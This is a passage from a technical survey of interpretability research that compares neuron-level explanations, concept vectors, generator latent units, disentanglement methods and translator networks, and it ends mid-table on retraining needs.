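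Some OpenAI employees were far more enthusiastic, and one suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, so its employees were not entirely impartial.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The researchers grouped each neuron's activations by the neurons that caused them and the neurons they affected, rather than by the meaning of the text alone. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect, but some were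 genuinely polysemantic.

Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description of the neuron's most common topic would often be enough. More impressively, the researchers could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions were also good enough to simulate strong activations and repair 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing a neuron.

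Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong, easily described activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how far the result extends by measuring how many neurons 23 open models must keep to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token. The same group plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure directly but had not published the results by the end of November.

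Part of the disagreement is about whether to define a neuron's role by its inputs or by its effects. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses inputs and splits a single neuron into several meanings, such as causation and the use of prepositions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses what a neuron adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Across their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

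This supports part of Cammarata's argument, although a neuron that adds one concept at a time can still add different concepts at different times. Some evidence also suggests that neurons are useful without further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

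## What each kind of explanation assumes about its model

Yeh and colleagues associated meaningful latent variables with specially built models, but described concept explanations as applicable, in principle, to neural networks in general.

The argument about latent units is that a unit has meaning only within one generative model, because that model's decoder determines how changing the unit changes the image. Other networks do not compute with the unit, so it explains only the model it belongs to.

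Concept explanations, such as concept vectors, work for networks without any special design because they use activations, which every neural network has. For example, anyone can run pictures with and without stripes through a network and compare the activations.

### What a latent unit can explain

Both premises about latent units are true, but the conclusion also requires assuming that an explanation of a network must refer to variables the network computes with.

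Methods that explain a classifier through a generator do not need this assumption. If changing a generator's colour unit turns a blue circle red and raises the coloured-shapes classifier's score from 0.1 to 0.9, the classifier responds to colour, whether or not it has anything like a colour unit of its own. The assumption is needed only for claims about how a network computes its answer, such as the claim that a certain layer represents colour. Traversing a separate generator gives no evidence about such claims.

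### Recipes and vectors

The argument about concept vectors conflates the method for finding a vector with the vector itself. Suppose a layer of the coloured-shapes classifier has two activations, colour and shape, in that order. The direction for "red" is then (1, 0). A second network might compute the same scores from a layer that has shape first and the negative of colour second. In that network, (1, 0) is the direction for "square", and "red" is (0, −1). Applying the method to the second network, using red and blue images, gives the right vector for "red", but the first network's vector is wrong there.

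The recipe requires a model that accepts examples of the concept as input and whose activations are accessible. A speech recogniser cannot take a photograph of stripes, and outsiders cannot see the activations of many commercial models. The recipe also returns a vector even for layers that have discarded the concept, so obtaining a vector does not show that a layer encodes the concept.

A vector can still be useful in another network if someone translates it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models from different families, LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. For each pair of models, they ran the same 12,800 neutral texts through both and fitted a linear map between the activations:

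$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b$$

This requires no concept labels. One adds a steering direction $\delta$ to the activations, so it becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$ in model B. A probe direction $w_A$ instead turns activations into a score. To score B's activations with it, one first translates them into A's coordinates, which gives $w_A^\top M_{B\to A}h_B$. The translated probe is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$.

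Translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Translated steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, translated vectors between language models and image classifiers trained without text. For each word, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word, and they did the same for each class of an image classifier. They fitted a rotation on some of the names and tested it on others. All 437 pairs of models showed some transfer in both directions, but the translated vectors had only 20–23% of the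 effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and about two thirds of the increase also went to related classes. Vectors from language models worked better in SDXL, an image generator trained with text. With these vectors, SDXL drew a different object from the one in the prompt in 55% of images, compared with 89% for its own vectors.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that the emotion vectors of some models have almost zero similarity to those of others, but could steer the other models after a map was fitted on 3,000 ordinary photographs. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also uses a fitted map, to move steering vectors from smaller language models to larger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that such transfer works if the two models'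 output vocabularies have a similar geometric orientation.

The procedure for finding a concept vector works on many networks, but transferring the vector itself from one network to another requires a map between them. Fitting that map takes access to both networks, and the vector usually loses some of its effect in the transfer. Likewise, anyone can train a β-VAE on a new collection of images, but unit 3 of one trained model may have no counterpart in another. The generator's edited images can be used with any classifier that accepts them, just as a set of striped pictures can be used with any image network.

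### The assumptions side by side

The table compares a generator's latent unit, when someone uses it to explain a separate classifier, with a concept vector in the classifier itself.

| Assumption | Latent unit of a generator | Concept vector in a general network |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The generator's code and the classifier's outputs; some methods also need the classifier's gradients | The classifier's activations, and usually its gradients or a way to change its activations |
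| Labels | None to train an ordinary VAE or GAN, but labels, pairs or inspection to match units to concepts | Examples with and without the concept, or inspection of directions found without labels |
| Linearity | None for a VAE's unit, since the decoder can be nonlinear; directions in a trained GAN are straight lines | The concept lies along one direction of the chosen layer |
| Independence | Most priors treat the units as independent | Fitting needs none, but correlated concepts can mix; some discovery methods require it |
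| Number of concepts | At most the number of latent units, fixed before training | Any number with labelled examples; discovery methods need a number or a dictionary size |
| Coverage of the data | The generator has learned to draw the relevant combinations | The examples show the concept without its usual companions |
| Retraining | Someone must have trained a generator for this kind of data | The network stays as it is; only a small added model needs training |

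The strongest assumption behind concept vectors is linearity. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* defines a steering function as one that turns the activations for an input into the activations for the same input with one concept changed. It notes that this function might not exist. For example, two sentences might produce the same activations while their changed versions produce different ones. Using a concept vector assumes that the function exists and that it adds the same vector to the activations for every input.

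### How the examples came about

Methods for general networks also make assumptions about where the data come from. Yeh and colleagues note that Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect assumes that concepts determine the image, which determines the output. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck instead assumes that the image determines the concepts, which determine the output. Concept vectors seem to need such assumptions only when someone interprets them. To call a direction "striped", one must assume that the striped and plain examples differ in no other way.

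Bahadori and Heckerman, whose work Yeh and colleagues describe, wrote down a model for cases where they do differ:

$$d = f_1(y) + \epsilon_1, \qquad c = d + h(u), \qquad x = f_2(u,d) + f_3(y) + \epsilon_2$$

Here $y$ is the class, $c$ is the recorded concept and $x$ is the image. The hidden influence $u$ affects both the image and the recorded concept, and $d$ is the part of the concept that $u$ does not affect. For example, annotators might mark "webbed feet" whenever a bird is on water, even if they can't see its feet. The presence of water is then $u$, and $h(u)$ is the error it adds. Estimating $d$ gave better concepts on simulated and real data. But this correction relies on assumptions about how the images and annotations arose, much as a generative model does.

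The choice of fitting method brings in assumptions too. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions given by

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and $\Sigma_W$ describes how the activations vary within each group. A large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference of averages. A small one reduces the weight of activations that vary a lot within a group. When both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and $\Sigma_W$ is invertible, setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the best possible detector.

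In the coloured shapes, $\Delta\mu$ for "square" is (1.6, 2). Within each group, colour has a variance of 0.36 and shape has none. If $\lambda$ is the average of these variances, 0.18, the direction is (0.26, 0.97), which is much closer to pure shape than the difference of averages, (0.62, 0.78). But this direction raises the classifier's score by only 0.10 per step, while the difference of averages raises it by 0.25 because it contains more colour.

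In all six model-concept combinations that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the best direction for detecting a concept was closer to the small-$\lambda$ end than the best direction for steering. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of averages did when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker do not attribute this to mixed concepts, and it may have other causes. Still, the recipe does not give a single vector for each concept, and a strong steering effect is not evidence that a vector is pure.

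### Recovering factors from a trained encoder

Leemann and colleagues state their assumptions openly and prove what follows from them. They consider a trained encoder, such as the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier, and ask when its activations reveal the generative factors without any labels. They assume that $K$ factors $z$ produced the images and that the activations are $e = Dz$, where $D$ is an unknown invertible matrix. The task is to find a matrix $M$, with one concept direction in each row, such that

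$$Me = PSz$$

where $P$ reorders the factors and $S$ rescales them.

Principal component analysis recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions in the activations. The coloured shapes violate the first two conditions. With the usual correlation of 0.8 between colour and shape, the first principal component is colour plus shape, with a variance of 1.8, and the second is colour minus shape, with a variance of 0.2. The first component separates red squares from blue circles. Balancing the collection removes the correlation, but both factors still have a variance of 1, so any two perpendicular directions fit equally well.

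Independent component analysis does not require directions to be perpendicular, but it usually assumes that the factors are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. These assumptions rule out correlated concepts and the Gaussian codes of many VAEs.

The two mechanism criteria mentioned earlier, under which factors change either disjoint sets of pixels or the image in perpendicular directions, do without assumptions about the factors' distribution. They concern the process that made the images, which nobody can inspect. Leemann and colleagues therefore assume a "faithful" encoder, one that keeps every factor and ignores any change in the image that no factor could cause. For such an encoder, the gradient of a concept's score shows which pixels its factor changes, so one can search for directions whose gradients do not overlap. The search minimises

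$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|A(x)A(x)^\top - I\big\|_F^2$$

where $A(x)$ contains the absolute gradients of all the concept scores, with each row scaled to length 1. Each off-diagonal entry of $AA^\top$ measures the overlap between two concepts. Leaving out the absolute values gives the criterion of perpendicular effects.

That weaker criterion also requires that the relative strength of the factors' effects differ between at least two images. Otherwise, a sky divided into left and right halves could equally well be divided into upper and lower halves.

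Experiments on two sets of artificial images confirmed the theory. Only the disjointness criterion recovered the factors when four bars occupied separate pixels, and only the perpendicularity criterion recovered them when a single bar changed in colour, width and position. Leemann and colleagues then trained four kinds of VAE on Shapes3D, each with one of three pairs of factors correlated. In 11 of the 12 cases, the disjointness criterion found better directions than the VAE's own units, raising the DCI score by up to 29%. PCA lowered the score in every case.

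The results for a classifier matter more here. It sorted the same kind of images into eight classes and had a layer of six activations. The table shows the DCI scores.

| Method | No added correlation | Strong correlation | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single activations | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Principal components | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Independent components | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
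| Perpendicular effects | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Disjoint effects | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Independent components were clearly best when the factors were uncorrelated. When the factors were correlated, the disjointness criterion led, but its lead over PCA in the middle column is within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues found that correlated factors can lower DCI, so comparing methods within a column is safer than comparing across columns.

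None of these scores is high, and the assumption of a faithful encoder may be part of the reason. The eight classes depended on four of the six factors, so the classifier had little need to encode an object's size, for example. The assumption suits a VAE better than a classifier because a VAE has to reconstruct the whole image.

Leemann and colleagues also searched for 30 directions in a classifier of bird photographs. One direction separated white birds from black ones, and the directions usually matched the dataset's bird attributes better than those from PCA or ICA. But the theorems guarantee recovery only when the number of true factors is known, and for these photographs both the factors and their number are unknown.

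### A direct comparison

*Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) tests both families on the same two datasets, dSprites and Shapes3D. It compares concept bottleneck models, VAEs trained on pairs of images that differ in only a few concepts, and a post-hoc method that predicts concepts from the hidden layers of a trained classifier.

They also argue that the two families have more in common than it seems. Nobody knows the true generative factors of real images, so annotators label what they perceive. A VAE trained with such labels therefore learns concepts, just as a bottleneck model does.

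The bottleneck models and the VAEs both needed a lot of supervision. Neither reached an average concept accuracy above 60% with less than about 40% of the training images labelled. The bottleneck models made better use of the labels, as expected, since their training directly rewards correct concept predictions.

The post-hoc method used only 500 labelled images, about 1% of the annotations, and still predicted the classifier's task well. Its concept accuracy depended on the task, and was high for a concept that fully determined the class and lower for concepts with less influence. This is a defect for labelling images but partly informative for explaining the classifier, because later layers cannot use a concept that an earlier layer has discarded. However, 500 examples may also be too few to find a concept that the classifier does represent.

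The VAEs had a different bias, towards what Kazhdan and colleagues call "loud" concepts, which change the image a lot. The reconstruction loss counts errors in pixels. Moving a white square of 10 by 10 pixels sideways by its own width changes 200 pixels, while shrinking it to 9 by 9 changes only 19. Encoding the movement therefore reduces the loss about ten times as much as encoding the change in size. When Kazhdan and colleagues made position much louder than the other concepts, the VAEs learned the others considerably worse, while the bottleneck models were much less affected. Colour can be loud or quiet depending on which colours a dataset contains, and the researchers see this as a problem for fairness.

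A VAE tends to encode concepts that change many pixels, while a classifier's layers tend to encode concepts that its labels depend on. Either kind of explanation can therefore leave out a concept that matters to the reader. The experiments are small, though, and they measure how well each method predicts concept labels, not how well it helps people understand a model.

### Steering several concepts at once

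In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied tests for disentangled codes to post-hoc methods. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science), and controlled how often certain values occurred together. They fitted probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder to two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

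Probes matched the known concepts best until the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.9, so labels are worth using when the concepts are known in advance. The sparse autoencoders did well on most measures of disentanglement. Most of their features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and predicting a concept as accurately as possible generally took about ten features.

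These scores suggest that turning up one feature should change one concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered the feature that best matched each concept and used a probe in the final layer to measure what changed. They defined a feature's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the target concept}|}{\sum |\text{change in each other concept}|}$$

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation. At 0.25, the unwanted changes add up to four times the intended one. A few features scored much higher, up to 1.29.

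The side effects were at least predictable. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. So two features that don't interfere with each other can still each change several concepts.

The sentences were simple and covered only four concepts. Mueller and colleagues also set each feature to five times its highest normal value, which may itself cause side effects. Even so, good scores for separate features do not guarantee that the features can be controlled separately, just as a good disentanglement score does not guarantee a clean traversal.

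### Five conditions for a reliable explanation

Madsen and colleagues, who built the language model Steerling-8B, argue that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee reliable explanations because ordinary training rewards only correct predictions. That training does not require a network to organise its activations into meaningful parts, so a method that looks for such parts afterwards relies on luck. They point out that probes can achieve high accuracy even on randomised representations. When a method blanks out part of an input, the network's response may mean little, because the network may never have been trained on such inputs.

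Two networks with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so a correct explanation of one may contradict a correct explanation of the other. One proposed remedy is to fix the list of concepts and how they contribute to the output before training, so that every model trained this way has the same interface.

They call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

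- Nativeness. The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement. The explanation predicts what an intervention will do. If it predicts a change of $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ in the score of output $y$ and the real change is $\Delta\ell_y$, then $|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$ for a chosen tolerance $\xi$.
- Validity. Training has prepared the model for the intervention. Steerling-8B, for example, learns from text with masked words, so masking a word to test its influence does not create an unfamiliar input.
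- Interpretation. Each variable's description says accurately what it encodes.
- Coverage. The variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

These conditions are a useful checklist for any explanation, including post-hoc ones. In the earlier bottleneck model, the "square" variable also encodes colour. The final score depends on that variable alone, so nativeness and coverage hold. We know exactly how each value affects the score, so agreement holds, and validity holds if we use only values that occur in the data. Only interpretation fails, because the variable doesn't represent just "square", and this makes the explanation wrong.

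The direction (1, 0) for "red" was found in the ordinary classifier of coloured shapes after training. The classifier computes its score from colour, and flipping the colour activation changes the score by exactly the predicted 0.8. Both colour values occur in the data, the name is correct, and colour accounts for the whole score. This post-hoc explanation meets all five requirements, although the classifier's training did nothing to ensure them.

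Madsen and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in particular cases. Their claim is about guarantees, and their own design guarantees less than the list may suggest. An architecture like theirs guarantees nativeness, and it guarantees agreement for direct changes to a concept's activation in the final sum. But training losses only encourage accurate names and high coverage, so someone still has to measure both. The validity of steering also depended on the extra training phases with injected vectors.

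### Replies to the case against post-hoc methods

Interventions can test a post-hoc claim directly. Mueller and colleagues froze two language models, changed their activations and measured the results. They found that many features change several concepts, and the models needed no special training for the test. Such a test is weaker than a proof because it covers only the inputs and concepts tried, but the interpretation of Steerling-8B's concepts also depends on tests with samples. Leemann and colleagues prove that some post-hoc methods are guaranteed to recover the factors behind the images if the methods' assumptions hold, though this does not show that the network uses those factors.

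A more practical reply is that most of the models people use were not built with named concepts. A hospital that wants to check the x-ray classifier it already uses learns little about it from a different, more interpretable model. If two equally accurate networks can work differently inside, a new model that matches the old one's accuracy may reach its diagnoses for different reasons. Replacing the classifier would make sense if the hospital cared more about future diagnoses than past ones and the new model were accurate enough. Madsen and colleagues say their approach can also apply to fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, but with weaker guarantees. The fine-tuned model would still differ from the one the hospital had been using.

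Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a built-in concept can also leak, and give the example of a variable named "sports" that encodes gender as well. The variable's contribution to a prediction can be numerically exact even though its name doesn't mention gender. Their training discourages such leakage but cannot rule it out. Detecting it would require varying gender in texts about sport and checking whether the variable changes, which is the same test that a concept vector needs.

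## Methods that join a generator to an existing network

If a hospital looks for concept vectors in its x-ray classifier, the vectors it finds come without images. It could use a generator to produce images, but the generator's latent units are not part of the classifier. Several methods try to provide both images and a connection to the existing network by training a translator between the activations of one network and the latent code of another. These methods don't fit either side of the distinction that Yeh and colleagues drew in 2022, because they can start from an ordinary network but need a purpose-built translator and usually a generator. They differ in which network they explain, which variables represent the concepts, and what must be retrained if the explained network changes.

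### Translating activations without losing information

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, leave the original network unchanged and attach an invertible network $T$ to one of its layers. Let $E$ be the layers up to that point and $G$ the rest, so that $f(x) = G(E(x))$. The translator splits the activations $z = E(x)$ into groups:

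$$T(z) = (\tilde z_0, \tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_K)$$

Each group from 1 to $K$ is a factor that should represent one concept, and $\tilde z_0$ is a residual for everything else. To change a concept, a user changes its factor, applies $T^{-1}$ and runs the remaining layers $G$ on the result.

$T$ has an exact inverse because it consists of simple blocks. Each block splits its input into two halves, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and computes

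$$\tilde h_1 = a(h_2)\,h_1 + b(h_2)$$

before changing $h_2$ in the same way with the help of $\tilde h_1$. The functions $a$ and $b$ are ordinary neural networks, which nobody has to invert. If $a(h_2) = 2$ and $b(h_2) = 1$, a value of 3 becomes 7, and subtracting 1 and dividing by 2 gives 3 again.

Training uses pairs of images that share a concept, such as two pictures of the same digit. The loss is lower for a translation in which all factors are independent and normally distributed, the factor for the shared concept has similar values in both images, and the other factors have unrelated values. A user can also define a concept with two sketches, for example one with round lines and one with angular lines. A style transfer algorithm then redraws the training images in both styles to make the pairs.

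Esser and colleagues tested whether the translated concepts still affect the original network. They took a classifier of randomly coloured digits, let one factor drift at random while holding the others fixed, translated the result back and ran the classifier's output layer on it. The predictions often changed with the digit factor but hardly at all with the colour factor. A classifier of animal faces responded to the softness of contours but not to greyness. This is good evidence about the original networks because their remaining layers produced the predictions.

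However, a translation can preserve all the information and still give a factor the wrong meaning. Suppose the layer has one activation for colour and one for shape, and someone trains $T$ on pairs from the collection of coloured shapes that share a shape. These pairs also share a colour 82% of the time, so a colour factor would be correlated between the two images, which the loss penalises. A "match" factor, the product of colour and shape, avoids this penalty, and a block can compute it exactly. Changing the shape factor then also flips the colour, as in the earlier VAE with labels for shape only. Preventing this requires pairs for both colour and shape, drawn from a balanced collection.

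Esser and colleagues saw something similar with photographs of faces, in a version they trained without pairs. Moving along a direction for beards also changed the person's apparent gender in three of four examples, which they attribute to the correlation between beards and gender in the photographs.

### Drawing what a layer keeps

An invertible translation of a layer cannot recover what the layer has already discarded. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, therefore add an autoencoder, whose code $\bar z$ describes the whole image. A second invertible network, $t$, combines the layer's activations $z$ with random numbers $v$ to give such a code:

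$$\bar z = t^{-1}(v \mid z), \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Drawing $v$ many times while keeping $z$ fixed gives a set of images that all fit the same activations. The layer has kept the properties that stay the same across the set and discarded those that vary.

For FaceNet, a face recognition network, the angle of the head varied more in deeper layers, as one would hope. Glasses remained visible at every layer. The researchers then used a translator like that of Esser and colleagues on the autoencoder's code to edit single properties of photographs, and gave the new images to FaceNet. Its output was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses, which suggests it may fail to recognise people who have put glasses on. This test runs the whole original network, but edited images can include unintended changes.

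The random numbers fill in details as often as they occur in the training data, which can mislead a viewer. Suppose a layer of the coloured-shapes classifier has kept only colour. Given the activations for a red image, $t$ should produce squares 90% of the time, because 90% of red images in the collection are squares. A set of ten samples has a 35% chance of containing no circles, which would make it look as if the layer had kept the shape.

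*Network-to-Network Translation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) uses the same kind of translator to connect two very different models, the language model BERT and the image generator BigGAN, so that captions produce pictures. Only the translator needs training. A caption such as "a blue bird" doesn't specify the pose or the background, so the translator's random input determines them.

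In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) replace the autoencoder with a frozen diffusion model and train an add-on that feeds it a classifier's last grid of activations. To show a concept, they reduce its part of the activations to a quarter and compare images generated from the same random seed before and after the change. For photographs of indigo buntings, three concepts corresponded to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches.

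Neukirch and colleagues also tested whether images generated from unedited activations preserve the classifier's top prediction. Across 10,000 images, the prediction stayed the same for 63% with ResNet50, an older network, and for 76% and 81% with two newer ones, ConvNeXt and SwinV2. Even in the best case, then, the prediction changes about a fifth of the time without any concept edits. When SwinV2 classified the images generated from ResNet50's activations, 65% of the predictions matched, slightly more than when ResNet50 classified them. Neukirch and colleagues take such results as a sign of robustness. The results may also mean that much of what makes the objects recognisable comes from the diffusion model, and not from anything particular to ResNet50.

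### VisCoIN and concepts at different strengths

The methods so far translate the activations of an existing layer. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, instead learn a new set of concepts and connect it to a generator. Their system, VisCoIN, starts with a trained classifier $f$ and a trained generator $G$, usually a version of StyleGAN2, and freezes both. It adds three trainable modules:

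- A concept extractor reads several hidden layers of $f$ and outputs a list of concept activations $\Phi(x)$.
- A predictor with one linear layer turns $\Phi(x)$ into class scores $g(x)$.
- A translator $\Omega$ turns $\Phi(x)$ into a latent code, from which the generator draws the image $\tilde x = G(\Omega(\Phi(x)))$.

Nobody labels the concepts in advance. To name a concept, a user multiplies its activation by a factor, typically up to 4, and watches how the image changes. For example, increasing one concept's activation enlarged the red eye of a bronzed cowbird. These changes are easier to interpret than a set of photographs that strongly activate the concept, because the user sees the same bird with the concept strengthened or weakened.

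One loss trains $g$ to give the same answers as $f$. Another compares the redrawn image with the original:

$$\|\tilde x - x\|_2^2 + \|\tilde x - x\|_1 + \beta\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(\tilde x, x) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde x), f(x)\big)$$

LPIPS measures perceptual difference, and the cross-entropy CE penalises a redrawn image that $f$ classifies differently. Other losses keep most concepts inactive for any one image, encourage the concepts to differ from one another, and keep latent codes close to the generator's average.

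Parekh and colleagues tested VisCoIN on faces (young or old), 200 bird species and 196 car models, using 64 concepts for faces and 256 each for birds and cars. They compared it with FLINT, an earlier network with unlabelled concepts but no pretrained generator. To test whether the concepts affect the prediction, they set the most relevant ones to zero, regenerated the image and measured how far $g$'s probability for its original prediction fell. The table gives the median fall, on a scale from 0 to 1.

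| Images | Accuracy, original classifier | Accuracy, VisCoIN | Accuracy, FLINT | Fall, VisCoIN | Fall, FLINT | Fall, random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.3% | 0.171 | 0.201 | 0.018 |
| Birds | 80.6% | 79.4% | 77.2% | 0.146 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Cars | 82.3% | 79.9% | 76.0% | 0.118 | below 0.001 | 0.016 |

VisCoIN loses little accuracy, and on birds and cars its concepts have a much larger effect on the predicted probability than FLINT's. But that probability comes from $g$, a new classifier that takes activations from the hidden layers of $f$ and approximates $f$'s outputs without using $f$'s later layers. The fall in $g$'s probability therefore doesn't show that the concepts affect $f$.

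Another of their tests does involve $f$. They generated images with one concept either turned up or switched off, then trained a simple classifier on $f$'s activations to distinguish the two. Its accuracy on birds, averaged over concepts, was 85%. The changes evidently affect $f$'s activations, but this does not show that its later layers use that information. Comparing $f$'s class scores for the same pairs of images would test this more directly.

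### What the translator loses and adds

VisCoIN also reports some of the clearest measurements of the information lost between a network and a generator. On birds, $g$ classified 79% of the original photographs correctly but only 58% of the redrawn ones. For many birds, the redrawn picture that a user inspects therefore lacks the information $g$ needs to classify the species.

The concepts also contain too little information for StyleGAN to rebuild a detailed photograph. Parekh and colleagues therefore add a second, unnamed set of numbers, which $g$ does not use for its predictions. These numbers determine five of the 14 vectors in the latent code and improve the reconstruction, but part of the image the user sees then comes from them rather than from the concepts.

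With the weight $\gamma$ set to 0, removing the relevant bird concepts had almost no effect on $g$'s probability (0.001). With $\gamma = 0.5$, the effect grew to 0.24, but the redrawn birds looked less like the originals. Parekh and colleagues suggest that a strong weight may lead the system to draw spurious features that satisfy the classifier. The measured effect of the concepts therefore depends partly on how strongly training pushes the pictures to satisfy $f$.

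They also acknowledge that a user cannot easily see a concept that the generator cannot draw, and that a concept can combine several properties. One face concept, for example, changed both a squint and a beard. The pictures at least make such mixtures easier to notice.

### Concepts in the generator's own code

*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier directly on a generator's code. Its model, GenCBM, encodes a medical image as 14 StyleGAN vectors of 512 numbers each and predicts labelled concepts from them. To locate a concept in the image, GenCBM changes the code along the concept's direction by different amounts and keeps the regions that change repeatedly.

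They prefer generative features for two reasons. An ordinary classifier may discard rare or subtle signs that seldom help its task, whereas a code that can rebuild the image should keep them. They also expect the generator's images to be more stable than gradient-based heat maps, which can be noisy.

GenCBM predicted the seven concepts in skin images with an average F1 score of 63%, equal to a model that also learned from human markings of where each concept appears. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.) On chest x-rays, it scored 39%, the same as an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The x-ray scores therefore give little support to the claim that generative features are more complete. The claim is also doubtful in principle for small signs, because a reconstruction loss favours concepts that change the image most. The examples of located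 concepts look more precise than the heat maps, but they are not a measured comparison.

In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) fitted concept vectors in the latent code of an existing chest x-ray autoencoder, using 250 images with a condition and 250 without it. For atelectasis, averaged vectors from two hospital datasets had a cosine similarity of 0.41, compared with about 0 for random vectors, so the direction partly carries over between datasets.

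They then moved each image's code along the vector and measured how much the changed area overlapped with the area marked for the condition, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1. They compared their method with Latent Shift, which uses a classifier's gradient to choose the direction.

| Condition | Latent Shift | Averaged concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.286 | 0.363 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.143 | 0.050 |
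| Mass | 0.141 | 0.064 |
| Atelectasis | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| Nodule | 0.009 | below 0.001 |

The concept vector did better only for an enlarged heart, which is large and always in about the same place. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder reproduces small features too poorly and that a single direction cannot represent a condition that appears in different parts of the lung. They call the study preliminary. Because the method doesn't use a classifier, the images show what the autoencoder associates with a disease label, not how any model makes a diagnosis.

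### Using text as the translation

For language models, the translation can be ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic train two copies of a model. One copy describes an activation vector $h$ in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training minimises the squared distance between $h$ and the rebuilt vector. The trained systems recover 60–80% of the variance.

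Researchers tested whether a description of the original model's activations is connected to what that model does. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt vectors from the old and new versions, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The steering succeeded in about half of the attempts, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Some of the resulting lines were odd, but the test did intervene on the original model.

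The descriptions can also contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that training for reconstruction made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Rewarding a description for the whole range of activations it fits, rather than for a single reconstructed vector, slowed the growth of such details and kept the gain in usefulness.

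### When the explained network changes

The methods differ considerably in what a user has to retrain after replacing the network.

| Method | Network explained | Where the concepts are | Training needed for a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esser and colleagues | The original, from one layer onwards | Factors of the translated activations | The translator |
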